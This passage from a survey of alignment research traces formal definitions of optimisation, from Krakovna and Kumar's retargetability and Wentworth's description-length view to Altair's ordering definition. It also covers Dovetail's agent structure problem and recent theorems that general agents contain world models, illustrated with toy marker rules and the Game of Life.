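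The choice of contexts also matters. If the contexts contain only other unchanging patterns, too far away to interact with the block, each leads to a different final board. The minimal property then has as many members as there are contexts, so the block does not narrow down the possible outcomes. The block resembles a bottle cap in this sense, but only if contexts with stray cells are left out.

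### Changing the target

Krakovna and Kumar call a pattern *retargetable* for a set of goals if there is one set of contexts in which a small change to the pattern can make it robust for any of those goals. One of their examples is a *glider gun*, a stationary pattern that repeatedly sends out gliders. Each goal is to have a glider in a particular quarter of the board, and rotating the gun switches between the four goals. The contexts contain only unchanging patterns that are out of the way of the gun and its gliders.

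Their other example is a pattern that works as a computer, reading an input x and calculating a function f(x). Each possible output is a goal, and changing the input changes the goal. Changing the input requires altering only a few cells, whereas rotating the gun alters many. But the rotation has a very short description, "turn it by 90 degrees", so whether the gun is retargetable depends on how one measures the size of a change.

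The computer also illustrates a possible conflict between robustness and retargetability. If a small change to its input gives it a new target, a context that makes this change will stop it from reaching its original target. Flint's robot had the same weakness. Krakovna and Kumar left open how far this trade-off extends and whether robustness or retargetability is the greater concern for AI safety.

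### The missing measure of size

Neither these definitions nor Flint's specifies how much smaller than the basin a target must be, and in the Game of Life it isn't clear how to compare their sizes. The simplest method is to count members, but many of the sets are infinite. For example, the block's basin among single-cell contexts is infinite with or without the sixteen bad positions, so counting gives the same size in both cases.

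Krakovna and Kumar also considered averaging the sizes of the patterns in a set, measured either by the number of live cells or by the smallest enclosing rectangle, and using the set's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. They thought Kolmogorov complexity might come closer to what was needed, but had not established that any of these measures worked. Using it would also change what "small" means, because a short description can fit only one board ("every cell is dead") or infinitely many ("the number of live cells is even").

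One reader suggested taking the logarithm of the number of states in a set, as in statistical physics. Another proposed counting the fewest cells one would have to turn on in an empty board for it to develop into a given pattern, but noted that this fails for infinite contexts.

Probability is another natural measure of size, but a discussion of *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* (2022) raised a problem with it. A system optimising for a target is likely to reach it, so the target has a high probability and no longer counts as small. Yudkowsky's formula avoids the problem by taking the target's probability from a reference distribution. On an infinite board, however, no distribution gives every finite pattern the same probability, so someone still has to choose which patterns are more likely than others.

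## Compression as a link between utility and small target sets (2021 to 2022)

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (John Wentworth, 2021) defines optimising a system as reducing the average number of bits needed to describe its state in some chosen code. Deciding which states are more likely than others effectively determines such a code, with shorter descriptions for likelier states. Morse code follows the same principle, giving the common letter E a single dot and the rare letter Q four symbols to make messages shorter on average.

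His example is Flint's building crew. A code based on the assumption that houses are likely needs few bits to describe a finished house and many to describe a pile of lumber. Builders who turn the lumber into a house therefore shorten the description, even if somebody first moves the lumber ten feet to the left.

### From utilities to code lengths

The best code for a probability distribution P describes state x in −log₂ P(x) bits. A state with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/4 takes two. The lengths need not be whole numbers, because a code can describe many states together and come close to these lengths on average.

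Wentworth works with two distributions, which he calls models. M₁ gives the probabilities of the states the system will actually be in. M₂ determines the code and stays fixed. The average length of a description is the sum, over all states x, of

P(x | M₁) × [−log₂ P(x | M₂)].

An optimiser changes M₁ so that this average falls, unless it is already as low as possible.

To turn a utility function u into a code, give each state a probability proportional to 2 to the power u(x). Dividing by the total of these powers, Z, makes the probabilities add up to 1:

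P(x | M₂) = 2^u(x) / Z, so −log₂ P(x | M₂) = log₂ Z − u(x).

Every extra unit of utility shortens a state's description by one bit. Since log₂ Z is the same for all states, the average length is log₂ Z minus the expected utility, so raising expected utility shortens the average description by the same amount. We can also work backwards from a code and define the utility of a state as minus the length of its description.

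For the eight cells, let the utility be the cell number. Z is then 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 510, and log₂ 510 is about 8.99. Describing cell 1 takes 7.99 bits and describing cell 8 takes 0.99. If the marker starts on a random cell (one of cells 1 to 4 for WALL), the four rules have these effects:

| Rule | Average length at the start | Average length after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| SLOPE | 4.49 bits | 0.99 bits |
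| FROZEN | 4.49 bits | 4.49 bits |
| LOOP | 4.49 bits | 4.49 bits |
| WALL | 6.49 bits | 6.49 bits |

Only SLOPE shortens the description overall. LOOP shortens it by one bit at each step from cell 3 to cell 8, but then lengthens it by seven bits when it returns to cell 1.

The derivation requires Z to be finite, which it always is if there are finitely many states with finite utilities. Leon Lang, who reviewed the post, noticed that Wentworth had not mentioned this assumption. If the row of cells were infinite, Z would be infinite and no such distribution would exist. Another reader raised the same problem by noting that there is no limit to how many paperclips someone might want, but no description can be shorter than zero bits.

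Wentworth's answer, applied to the row, is to cut it off at cell n and let n grow. The constant is then about n + 1, so the description of cell 8 takes about n − 7 bits, which grows without limit. But cell 9 always takes one bit less than cell 8, so cells can still be compared even though the endless row has no actual code.

### Fewer states and shorter descriptions

The average length is the entropy of M₁ plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of M₁ from M₂. The entropy is the average length in the best possible code for the states that occur, and the divergence is the average number of extra bits needed when the code is designed for M₂ instead. A marker on a random cell has an entropy of 3 bits and a divergence of 1.49 bits. After SLOPE has moved it to cell 8, the entropy is 0 and the divergence is 0.99 bits. Of the 3.5 bits saved, 3 come from making the marker's position predictable.

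These 3 bits connect the definition to Flint's. SLOPE reduces eight possible states to one, which is compression in the ordinary sense, since anyone who knows that SLOPE has finished needs no further information to locate the marker. The same process also increases utility when measured with a code that favours the right-hand end.

However, a change can shorten the average description while increasing the number of possible states. Suppose the marker is certainly on cell 1, and a machine moves it to a random one of cells 5 to 8. The number of possible states rises from one to four, but the average description falls from 7.99 bits to 2.49. A reader of Wentworth's post gave the example of someone who wants a wall with as many pigeonholes as possible. There are more ways to arrange many holes than few, so adding holes seems to make the wall harder to describe. Wentworth replied that the code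 can give smooth walls even longer descriptions. This preserves the equivalence with utility, but conflicts with the intuition that optimising means moving many states into few.

When the entropy is fixed, only the divergence can fall, and Wentworth interprets optimisation in this case as making the world look as much as possible like M₂. He also shows how to keep the entropy constant by adding variables to the state. For SLOPE, we can add a record of the starting cell and use a code that treats all eight records as equally likely. The entropy is then 3 bits before and after, because the record preserves the information that the marker's position loses. The divergence falls from 4.49 to 0.99, and this fall accounts for the whole saving.

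Without such a record, "make the world look like M₂" is misleading. M₂ gives cell 8 a probability of only about one half, yet SLOPE does best by putting the marker there every time. One commenter made the general point that an optimiser able to produce any distribution would choose the best state with certainty.

### What the number of bits measures

SLOPE's saving of 3.5 bits depends on the unit of utility, so it does not measure how strongly SLOPE optimises. Making each cell worth two units instead of one doubles the saving to 7 bits without changing the preferences. Yudkowsky's formula gives SLOPE 3 bits in both cases, because it uses only the ranking.

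Wentworth acknowledges this freedom in his derivation, but he later claimed that compression, unlike utility, gives a meaningful sense in which a change is large or small. He was replying to a reader called localdeity, who had objected to the title of the post. The reader imagined a world whose state takes 100 bits to describe, and a person who likes three quarters of its states, scattered without pattern. Moving the world into a state the person likes reduces 100 bits only to 99.58, however much the person cares. Wentworth considered this a strength, because the person has a very large target and is easy to satisfy. He is right about the figures 100 and 99.58, which come from counting states, but the average length in his definition is not a count of states, and it changes with the unit of utility.

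localdeity also doubted that bits track effort. Ten heavy rocks lie in a wall of a hundred pigeonholes, in ten rows of ten. One person wants them all in the bottom row and another wants them all in the top row. Each goal picks out one arrangement from about 17 trillion, or 44 bits, but lifting the rocks to the top takes far more work. Wentworth replied that energy matters because people could have used it to optimise something else, so a full calculation would have to include the rest of the world. That may be so, but it makes the calculation much harder, and the reader still thought it easy to construct cases in which the shrinkage has little to do with either utility or cost.

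### A free choice of model

The equivalence leaves the arbitrary-target problem where it was, because M₂ is as free as the utility function it replaces. If FROZEN's marker is on cell 3, a model that gives cell 3 nearly all the probability describes it in almost no bits. A model that is certain of a system's complete history describes that history in zero bits, which is the proof that any behaviour maximises some utility, in different units. (Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on a freely chosen model in this way.)

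As with utility, it helps to require one model to work from every starting cell, because only the uniform model then fits FROZEN. But someone still has to choose to limit the model to the marker's present cell.

Looking inside the system may not settle which model is correct. Wentworth explains that M₁ belongs to an observer and M₂ describes what the world is being optimised towards. Neither model represents an optimiser's beliefs, and there may be no separate optimiser.

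In a discussion of his follow-up, *Optimization at a Distance*, Wentworth suggested considering only what a system does to things outside itself. A rock can arguably count as optimising itself, but a room stays basically the same after somebody throws a rock into it. A reader replied that a rock could affect distant things through a person who presses buttons according to the rock's internal state, and asked where the boundary would be in that case. The restriction excludes the least interesting cases, but M₂ can still be any model of the things outside the system.

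Wentworth suspected that the neuroscientist Karl Friston had already had the same idea, and a commenter on his post confirmed it. Friston's theory of active inference includes the same average description length, with a probability distribution in place of a utility function, and adds a term for the information an agent expects to gain. In Friston's version, the average uses the agent's own beliefs about what will happen, whereas M₁ is an observer's account, a difference that matters whenever the agent is wrong.

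### Maximising expected utility and succeeding

An agent that maximises expected utility chooses the action with the best expected results, given its beliefs. *Formal Philosophy and Alignment Possible Projects*, a 2022 research plan by Ramana Kumar, Abram Demski and two doctoral students in logic and philosophy of science, points out that such an agent can do this perfectly and still fail every time if it is deluded about the world. The four wanted to find the principles that connect choosing well according to one's own beliefs with succeeding.

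Suppose an agent moves the marker with two buttons, left and right, and wants it as far right as possible. The buttons work normally, but the agent is certain that somebody has swapped them and that its sensor reports cells at random. It presses left until the marker is on cell 1. It believes the marker is on cell 8, which takes 0.99 bits to describe. The marker's actual position takes 7.99 bits, the longest description possible.

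More evidence won't help this agent, because it gives the truth a probability of zero and no observation can raise that. If it had started with even a one-in-a-thousand belief that the buttons and the sensor were working, five correct readings would have made it about 97 per cent sure of the truth, because each is eight times as likely on that hypothesis as on the other. It would then be moving the marker right.

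A *grain of truth* condition requires an agent to start with some probability on the true hypothesis. *Formal Philosophy and Alignment Possible Projects* describes two strategies for meeting it, "be big, or grow". An agent can consider an enormous class of hypotheses from the start, as in Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable explanation of the data. Or it can start with fewer hypotheses and add more in a way that guarantees it will approach the truth.

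Even a grain of truth may not be enough, because if pressing the wrong button once destroys the marker, the agent cannot learn from the mistake. The plan notes that nothing can do well in a sufficiently adversarial world with traps, and leaves open whether a theory should exclude such worlds.

### The missing theorem

In August 2022 the same four researchers published *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization*, which tries to connect expected utility with Flint's definition. They hoped to prove something like "expected utility maximisers are robust optimisers", and thought the theorem would probably concern how many acts are available to an agent. As the agent gets more acts to choose from, the system containing it should reach its target more robustly.

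They first assigned probabilities and utilities to whole trajectories. The probability that the marker is on cell 8 at a given time is the total probability of the trajectories that pass through cell 8 at that time. The utility of a set of trajectories is the average of their utilities, weighted by each one's probability given that some trajectory in the set occurs. An agent maximises expected utility by choosing the act whose possible consequences have the highest average utility.

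The four did not settle what an act is. It could be a choice of which set of trajectories the future will belong to, or a choice of the rule that governs the system. If the agent is part of the state, its acts follow from how it is built, and choosing a kind of agent amounts to choosing a starting state. They wanted to know when these accounts lead to the same decisions. They also left open whether expected utility maximisers have especially large basins of attraction, or reach their targets by shorter paths than other agents.

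Measuring a target's size by its probability also remained difficult. One reader proposed using entropy instead, so that a stronger optimiser is one whose final state is easier to predict. The four replied that for continuous states the usual formula depends on the choice of coordinates. If a ball is equally likely to be anywhere along a one-metre track, the formula gives 0 bits in metres and 6.64 bits in centimetres. Measuring entropy relative to a fixed distribution avoids this, but requires someone to choose that distribution.

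The two doctoral students in the group of four hold that all probabilities and possibilities are relative to somebody's beliefs. The group therefore proposed treating Flint's state space as an agent's map of what could happen, and the target as that agent's goal. This makes his definition easier to connect with decision theory. It also means that a deluded agent's map may contain a large basin leading to its target even though the real system has none.

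The hoped-for theorem therefore needs a condition on beliefs as well as on acts. If the deluded agent had only the right button, it would have to press it, and the marker would reach cell 8 from every start. Adding the left button gives the agent more possible acts, but the marker then ends up on cell 1.

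## Altair's ordering definition (2023)

Altair defines optimisation as a system moving, over time, to states that rank higher in some ordering of its states. He keeps Yudkowsky's formula but applies it to the change between two states instead of to a single outcome. He published the definition in March 2023 in two unfinished posts, *Draft: Introduction to optimization* and *Draft: The optimization toolbox*. He warned that they might not reflect his best understanding, and said he was posting them because he had worked on the project for too long while the world was moving too fast.

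### What kind of ordering

In order theory terms, Altair's ordering is *weak*, because it allows ties, and *total*, because any two states are comparable. Without totality, a system could move between two incomparable states, and whether it had improved would be undefined. Totality is Completeness applied to states instead of lotteries, so the ordering cannot represent the preferential gap that Thornley's agent has between the egg and the album.

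In the rocket's ordering, all states with the samples safely on Earth tie at the top, and nearly all other states tie at the bottom. A state with the samples waiting on the launch pad therefore ranks no higher than one where they blew up after launch, although only the waiting samples can still get to Earth. Altair ranks a state by what it is rather than by what it is likely to lead to. Someone could also calculate a state's prospects, but only after ranking the states it might lead to.

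Altair avoids the phrase "preference ordering" because it suggests an agent with the preference represented in its mind, which he considers a useful special case but not a defining feature. The ordering is also "emphatically not" a utility function. He does not attach numbers to the states even for convenience, partly because the numbers would not be unique. Doubling them all, for example, leaves the order unchanged.

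His other reason is that infinite sets allow more exotic orderings. Suppose a house-hunter always prefers the larger house, and considers price only if two houses are the same size. If size and price can be any real numbers, no way of numbering the houses reproduces this ranking. Each size would need a separate interval of numbers, and the number line does not have room for that many.

### Bits gained and lost

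The *absolute optimisation* of a state x is Yudkowsky's score:

A(x) = −log₂ P(a state at least as good as x).

The *relative optimisation* of a move from x to y is the difference between the two scores:

A(y) − A(x).

In Altair's example, somebody flips three coins and wants as many heads as possible.

| Heads | Arrangements | Chance of at least as many | Absolute optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
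| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| 2 | 3 | 4/8 | 1 bit |
| 1 | 3 | 7/8 | 0.19 bits |
| 0 | 1 | 8/8 | 0 bits |

Starting from three tails, turning over the first coin gains 0.19 bits, the second 0.81 and the third 2. In general, n heads from n coins score n bits, but k heads score less than k bits when 0 < k < n, because getting heads on the first k coins is only one of several ways to get at least k heads.

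Altair is not sure he likes the measure's zero point. A state in the middle of the ranking scores one bit, but he feels that an average state should score zero and the worst state should have a negative score. He compares absolute optimisation to voltage, which is meaningful only as a difference between two points, and expects relative optimisation to be more useful.

On the eight cells, with equal probabilities, relative optimisation gives these results:

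| Rule | Ranking | Move | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLOPE | Higher is better | 4 to 8 | 2.32 |
| FROZEN | Any | 3 to 3 | 0 |
| LOOP | Higher is better | 3 to 8 | 2.58 |
| LOOP | Higher is better | 8 to 1 | −3 |
| LOOP | Any | Once round, back to the start | 0 |

Taking the difference removes one kind of arbitrary target. FROZEN's absolute score was 3 bits if somebody declared cell 3 the best, but its gain is 0 under every ordering because no state can rank above itself. Any system that returns to its starting state also has a gain of 0, because its gains and losses along the way cancel. LOOP still gains bits over part of its circuit, and anyone can rank a system's states in the order it visited them, provided it visited none of them twice. Altair therefore treats the ordering as an input to the definition and leaves how to infer it from the system for later work.

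FROZEN's score of zero also depends on keeping the same probabilities throughout. Altair allows them to change with time, since an observer may expect a system to drift. Suppose all eight cells seem equally likely at first, but later an observer would expect the marker to be on one of cells 1 to 5. A marker that stays on cell 4 then goes from 0.68 bits to 1.32 bits, because it has held its position when the observer expected it to slip back. This might be right for a swimmer holding still in a current, but whoever applies the definition has to decide whether to expect drift.

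The formula works even if there are infinitely many states and each has a probability of zero, because it uses the total probability of all states at least as good as the one reached. Suppose the states are the numbers from 0 to 1, all equally likely, and lower is better. A state of 0.01 scores 6.64 bits, and exactly 0 scores infinitely many. Altair accepts the infinity because hitting exactly 0 would be infinitely surprising. But the score then has no upper limit. If the square-root program's states are ranked by closeness to √2, each further correct digit adds about 3.3 bits, so an ideal computer would keep gaining bits forever by refining an answer that was already good enough.

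### Improvement compared with a default

A system may move up an ordering by default, so the toolbox draft adds *counterfactual optimisation*. We choose a set of starting states and a length of time, then average the relative optimisation from those states. The counterfactual optimisation of one starting state is its own relative optimisation minus this average.

The result depends on which starting states we choose. If they are SLOPE's eight cells, SLOPE gains 1.91 bits on average over ten steps. A marker starting on cell 4 gains 2.32 bits and scores 0.41, the difference from the average. One starting on cell 8 gains nothing and scores −1.91. These scores average zero over the eight starts under any rule, so they can only show which starts gain more than others. We also need starting states without the slope to find out whether the slope itself makes a difference.

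Altair says that these measures allow a more precise discussion of bottle caps as optimisers. For example, suppose that in WALL cells 1 to 4 tie at the top of the ordering and cells 5 to 8 tie at the bottom, so being on the left is worth 1 bit and being on the right is worth 0. The marker starts on the left and stays there, so its relative gain is 0. Its counterfactual optimisation depends on what we compare it with.

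| What we compare WALL with | Average gain there | WALL's counterfactual optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| All eight starting cells, with the wall | 0 | 0 |
| Cells 1 to 4 without the wall, after ten steps | −0.31 | +0.31 |
| Cells 1 to 4 without the wall, in the long run | −0.5 | +0.5 |

Without the wall, the marker wanders over the whole row and eventually spends half its time on the right, losing half a bit on average. Compared with that baseline, the wall accounts for half a bit, although the marker never improved its position. Whether a cap counts as optimising therefore depends on the baseline, as it did for Filan. Relative optimisation classifies the cap the way most people want, but it classifies a guard who spends all night keeping thieves away from a painting the same way.

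A reader of the toolbox draft was surprised to find bottle caps under this heading. The reader thought a cap was not an optimiser because it stops keeping the water in if somebody changes its surroundings, which is a point about robustness.

### Robustness and where the optimiser is

Altair defines robustness as how much of the starting state can change before the system stops achieving impressive levels of optimisation. He doubts that a single number can express this. Flipping one bit in a computer's memory may reverse the sign of its goal, whereas moving a particle on the other side of the world will make no difference unless the particle becomes a cosmic ray and hits that memory.

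Altair considered measuring how steeply the gain changes as each quantity in the state varies, but units of position and momentum are not directly comparable. He also thinks robustness matters because people are uncertain about what might happen. He therefore prefers to put a probability distribution over starting states and look at the spread of gains.

As an example, Altair proposed an experiment in Conway's Game of Life, using a glider gun on an otherwise empty board. States are ordered by the number of gliders on the board. The experimenter flips one cell, runs the board for 1,000 steps and counts the gliders, then repeats this from the original board for each other cell. The best-known gun emits a glider every 30 steps, so an undamaged one would produce about 33. Altair expected a sharp division, with most changes either not reducing the count or destroying the gun and leaving almost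 no gliders. The distribution of results would show how gracefully the gun fails. He wanted to run the experiment, but the draft contains only the proposal.

It makes sense to count the gliders at the end rather than the bits gained. If somebody moves SLOPE's marker from cell 4 to cell 7 before SLOPE starts, the gain falls from 2.32 bits to 1, even though the marker still finishes on cell 8. The gain is smaller only because the disturbance moved the marker closer to cell 8.

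The same kind of experiment could apply Dovetail's rough method for locating an optimiser. The experimenter changes small groups of cells on a board known to optimise strongly, and the optimiser is "in" the cells whose change destroys the optimisation. Some optimisation has no such location. Altair calls evolution a non-localised optimiser because life would eventually return to any cleared square mile of the earth's surface.

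He also saw how the method could give a false result. Changing some blank cells might create a moving pattern that hits the gun, even though those cells were not part of it. Changing one cell at a time makes such accidents less likely. An experimenter should also establish that the system optimises before looking for the optimiser. Removing WALL's wall changes where the marker ends up, so an experimenter who skipped this step would mistake the wall for an optimiser.

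### Optimisation over time

Altair proposes using "optimisation power" for bits gained per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics, although many writers use the term for Yudkowsky's score. He describes three ways the total number of bits might change over time. In the first, it grows exponentially, which he considers extremely common. In the second, the state gets worse for a while and then improves sharply, as when somebody invests money. He thinks this could indicate an agent that understands the trade-off. In the third, the total barely changes until it suddenly rises by a large amount, perhaps because an agent was gathering resources and waiting.

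But the shape is weak evidence by itself. SLOPE moves one cell at every step, yet its power rises from 0.19 bits on the first step from cell 1 to 1 bit on the last, because fewer cells remain ahead of it each time. The rocket gains all its bits on landing, because its ordering has hardly any levels between success and failure.

*Order-theoretic optimization*, a later page on Dovetail's research wiki, reduces the definition to two orderings, one of states and one of times. A system is optimising if its trajectory goes up the state ordering as time passes. The definition uses only the order of moments, so time can run continuously or in steps. Dovetail prefers this generality because theorems with fewer assumptions apply to more real systems, and because a simpler definition makes it easier to see which claims are true. The group hopes to prove general theorems and then apply them to particular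 AI systems, so that engineers and regulators won't need to know any order theory.

"Going up" could mean that the state never falls, or only that it finishes higher than it began. The stricter reading would exclude any agent that accepts a temporary loss for a later gain. It would also include FROZEN, whose state never falls, unless the definition required at least one rise. Under the looser reading, LOOP optimises from cell 1 to cell 8 but not over the whole circuit.

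Two orderings are also not enough for most comparisons of strength. SLOPE climbs further from cell 1 to cell 8 than from cell 3 to cell 6, since the longer climb includes the shorter one. But the orderings don't determine whether a climb from 1 to 4 is greater than one from 5 to 8. If the cells are equally probable, the first gains 0.68 bits and the second gains 2. Dovetail therefore adds measures of strength for systems with more structure. With only an ordering, one can measure height and duration. A probability distribution adds bits and power, and an identifiable optimiser adds robustness, retargetability and expected utility.

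Systems that eventually visit all their states cause a further problem. In an *ergodic* system, the long-run share of time that a trajectory spends in each region doesn't depend on where it starts. If we use those shares as the reference distribution, the system spends at most 1/2ᵇ of its time in states that score b bits or more. LOOP scores 3 bits on one step in eight. An ergodic system would almost never be in a state that scores 100 bits, and it would not stay there.

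Dovetail suggests that optimisation may be temporary because the laws governing physical systems are often ergodic. Any claim that a system optimises then has to specify a period. Flint similarly proposed requiring a system's tendency to last only until some time T.

### Balls, rockets and agents

The ordering definition does not exclude simple attractors, so the probes rolling into a crater qualify just as the rocket does. Altair notes that the probes would reach the bottom almost regardless of what was inside them, whereas the rocket needs very specific machinery even to get off the ground but achieves an outcome he finds much more impressive. The number of bits does not depend on the machinery, however, and a long enough SLOPE can score more bits than any rocket.

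Altair and Dovetail accept this result, as they do for the ball in the valley, and use the concept of an agent to pick out the more dangerous systems. This avoids a difficulty Flint had with the metal bar, because they don't need a threshold of robustness that separates dull systems from interesting ones. However, passing a test for optimisation alone would be little evidence that an AI system is dangerous, since a falling rock would also pass. *Defining agents*, another page on the wiki, treats detecting optimisation as only a first step towards detecting agents, on the grounds that successful agents are optimisers.

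*Agent* describes Dovetail's model of an agent, which has five parts: a boundary, input and output channels, a world model, a representation of values, and a mechanism, such as planning, that uses the world model and values to choose actions. The argument for the world model starts from the ordering definition. Actions that move the state up the ordering in one environment may move it down in another. In the earlier example, moving right is correct when the prize is on cell 8 but not when it is on cell 1. Anything that reliably moves the state up the ordering in many different environments must therefore use information about which one it is in. This is a good argument that its actions must depend somewhat on observations, but a thermostat's actions do too, and few people would say that a thermostat has much of a world model.

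### The agent structure problem

The *agent structure problem* asks when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. According to Dovetail's *Agent structure problem*, Garrabrant wrote a short post about the idea in 2019, and Wentworth later popularised it and offered a bounty for progress. A commenter on Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) suggested a pathogen as a possible counterexample, because it might steer a whole population into coughing without planning anything. The commenter did not think this ruled the idea out.

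Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) describes the theorem he would like to prove. A *policy* receives an observation at each step, updates its memory and returns an action, and the environment responds with the next observation. Altair calls it a policy because it may not be an agent. The researcher runs every policy in every environment for some length of time, discards those that perform badly, and asks what the remaining policies have in common.

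The environments have to be varied. If they are all mazes without loops, a policy of keeping to the left-hand wall always gets out, and it has no interesting structure. A lookup table is harder to exclude. It lists an action for every possible sequence of observations, so it can copy the behaviour of any successful policy without containing a model, a plan or a goal. But such tables are enormous. With two possible observations at each step, there are more than a billion sequences after 30 steps. Altair therefore proposes a limit on the length of a policy's description. A policy within this limit that does as well as the table must somehow compress the table, and Altair hopes that this compression requires the structure of an agent.

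He wants a function f such that

degree of agent structure ≥ f(description length, running time, shortfall from ideal performance),

where an ideal agent has degree 1 and a lookup table perhaps has degree 0. The guaranteed minimum should approach 1 as policies run for longer, come closer to ideal performance and have shorter descriptions. The limit on length must still leave room for a real agent, because no ten-line program can do very much.

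Altair says this isn't yet a conjecture, because he hasn't defined most of the quantities in it, including performance. He would prefer to define performance using only an ordering of environment states, as in his definition of optimisation, rather than the obvious choice, expected utility. He doesn't know when an ordering of single states is enough to rank collections of trajectories, one for each environment.

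Dovetail thinks either answer would be useful. If the idea is mostly right, someone could put a lower bound on how agentic a system is by observing only its behaviour. If it is wrong, systems can perform well in a wide range of environments without being agents, and Dovetail infers that such systems would be less dangerous. This inference is open to Demski's objection that a controller that never plans may still be badly misaligned.

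### Results in 2025 and 2026

Altair wrote in the March 2025 *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* that the group had published no papers because it had no real results yet, apart from small ones in two posts. The first substantial theorem came from outside the group, in *General agents need world models* by Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025). They proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be extracted from the agent's choices.

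The method offers the agent a bet. Suppose that pressing a button on cell 4 moves the marker to cell 5 with an unknown probability p, and otherwise does nothing. The agent starts elsewhere and can always get back to cell 4. It achieves its goal if it moves left first and at most 50 of its next 100 presses succeed, or if it moves right first and more than 50 succeed. The agent cannot affect how often the button works, so a capable agent starts with the move paired with the more likely result. Its first move therefore shows whether p is above or below about one half. Repeating the bet with numbers other than 50 gives a closer estimate.

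If the agent never chooses at random, the error in the estimate is at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Here n is the depth of the goals (the number of stages in the longest one). δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of success may fall below the best possible. For a perfect agent with p = 0.7 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.065.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), a paper from Dovetail, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they can only partly observe. For agents that choose at random, δ must be below one half, because in the bet an agent that picks its first move by tossing a fair coin succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, and its choice gives no information about p. When δ is below one half, the error still shrinks in proportion to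 1/√n.

Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals the agent must be able to achieve. The original theorem requires success at every goal of depth n, and the number of these goals grows doubly exponentially with n. In the new version, the number grows only exponentially. When n is 10, 2ⁿ is about a thousand, while 2 to the power 2ⁿ has 309 digits. *What Capable Agents Must Know* proves a related result, that an agent with a low average shortfall over many tasks must have a world model and a memory resembling beliefs. The proof does not assume that the agent is optimal or deterministic.

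These theorems support one part of Dovetail's model, but they establish only a weak kind of world model. The extraction method shows that an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the environment's probabilities, but not that the agent stores those probabilities or plans with them. The method would also recover them from a lookup table that listed the right action for every history and goal. The theorems also concern agents that accept new goals on request, whereas Altair's definition covers systems that only ever rise in one ordering.

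In *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* (2026), Dovetail fellow Winter Cross obtained a result about the internal structure of policies. Cross assumes that each policy is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input one symbol at a time. The environment keeps growing, and a policy's performance is the sum of its chances of success over all starting states and goals. A policy is more robust than another if its performance eventually grows faster.

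A finite lookup table runs out of entries as the environment grows and can then only return a default action, so it has at most a fixed advantage over a policy that always takes that action. Any policy more robust than every such single-action policy must take at least two different actions, each in response to infinitely many inputs. A machine with finitely many internal states can do this only by looping through states, so it must contain at least two separate loops, one for each action.

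Cross takes the loops as a sign that the policy uses some pattern shared by many inputs, but says they are far from enough to make it an agent. The condition is also hard to meet, because growth rates ignore constant factors. If the prize is at the right-hand end in half of all worlds, "always move right" succeeds half the time in a row of any length. A policy that reads the sign and always succeeds does only twice as well. It is therefore no more robust by this measure, and the theorem does not apply to it.

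## Can any outcome be called the target? Simplicity as a test (2023 to 2026)

Under Altair's definition, a trajectory can gain many bits just because somebody chose the ordering afterwards. Suppose the marker starts on cell 3 under WALL and happens to be on cell 2 when somebody looks. If that person ranks cell 2 first and ties the other seven cells, the marker has gone from 0 bits to 3, the most SLOPE can gain on eight cells. This gain grows with the number of states and can be infinite if the states vary continuously. Utility functions over complete histories have the same problem.

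In *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, Altair doesn't think it would be fair to rule out such orderings by definition, because an optimisation process could aim at any ordering, however odd. In *Draft: Detecting optimization* (2023), he asks how to infer the ordering from a system's behaviour and argues that probability theory has already solved an almost identical problem.

### Twenty heads

A fair coin is equally likely to produce any particular sequence of 20 flips, with a probability of 1 in 1,048,576. Twenty heads in a row is therefore no less likely than any jumbled sequence, yet anyone who saw it would conclude that the coin wasn't fair. Altair's explanation is that people implicitly compare several hypotheses about the coin. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E:

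P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is the *prior*, the probability of the hypothesis before we consider the evidence. P(E) is the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels when we compare two of them.

Altair assigns a low prior to a coin that always lands heads, since he doesn't think he has ever seen an unfair coin. Suppose, for illustration, that one coin in a thousand always lands heads and the rest are fair. Before the flips, the odds are 999 to 1 in favour of a fair coin. Twenty heads in a row are certain with the rigged coin and have about a one in a million chance with a fair one, so afterwards the odds are about 1,050 to 1 in favour of the rigged coin. If only one coin in a million were rigged, the odds after the flips would be roughly even.

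Now suppose the flips give a jumbled sequence. A coin built to produce exactly that sequence would also have made it certain. But there are more than a million possible sequences, and before the flips nobody had a reason to expect a coin built for this one. If one coin in a thousand follows a preset sequence, and all sequences are equally common, the prior probability of the matching coin is about one in a billion. After the flips, the odds are still 999 to 1 in favour of a fair coin.

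Altair applies the same reasoning to a system that ends up in some state. Either it got there by chance, or it contains a mechanism that moved it there. Chance has the higher prior, but if the state looks special, a mechanism may explain it well enough to outweigh that. If the state looks random, a mechanism aimed at that particular state has a negligible prior. The argument assumes some idea of how the system normally behaves, since someone who doesn't know how coins behave has no reason to be surprised by twenty heads.

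### Programs as hypotheses

Altair uses Kolmogorov complexity to avoid relying on intuition about which states look special. The hypotheses are all possible programs, and each extra bit of length halves a program's prior probability. The binary digits of π look like coin flips, and few people would recognise them, but a short program prints them. Once somebody notices the match, that program is a far better explanation than a fair coin.

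Suppose a state takes n bits to write out in full, and all such states are equally likely by chance. A particular state x then has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. The shortest program that prints x has length K(x) and a prior of about 2^−K(x), and it makes x certain. Compared with chance, x therefore favours the program by a factor of about

2^(n − K(x)).

The exponent is the number of bits by which x can be compressed. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023) call it *negentropy* in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, and interpret it as measuring how implausible it is that the state arose at random from equilibrium. A random state can be compressed by k bits or more with probability less than about 1 in 2ᵏ.

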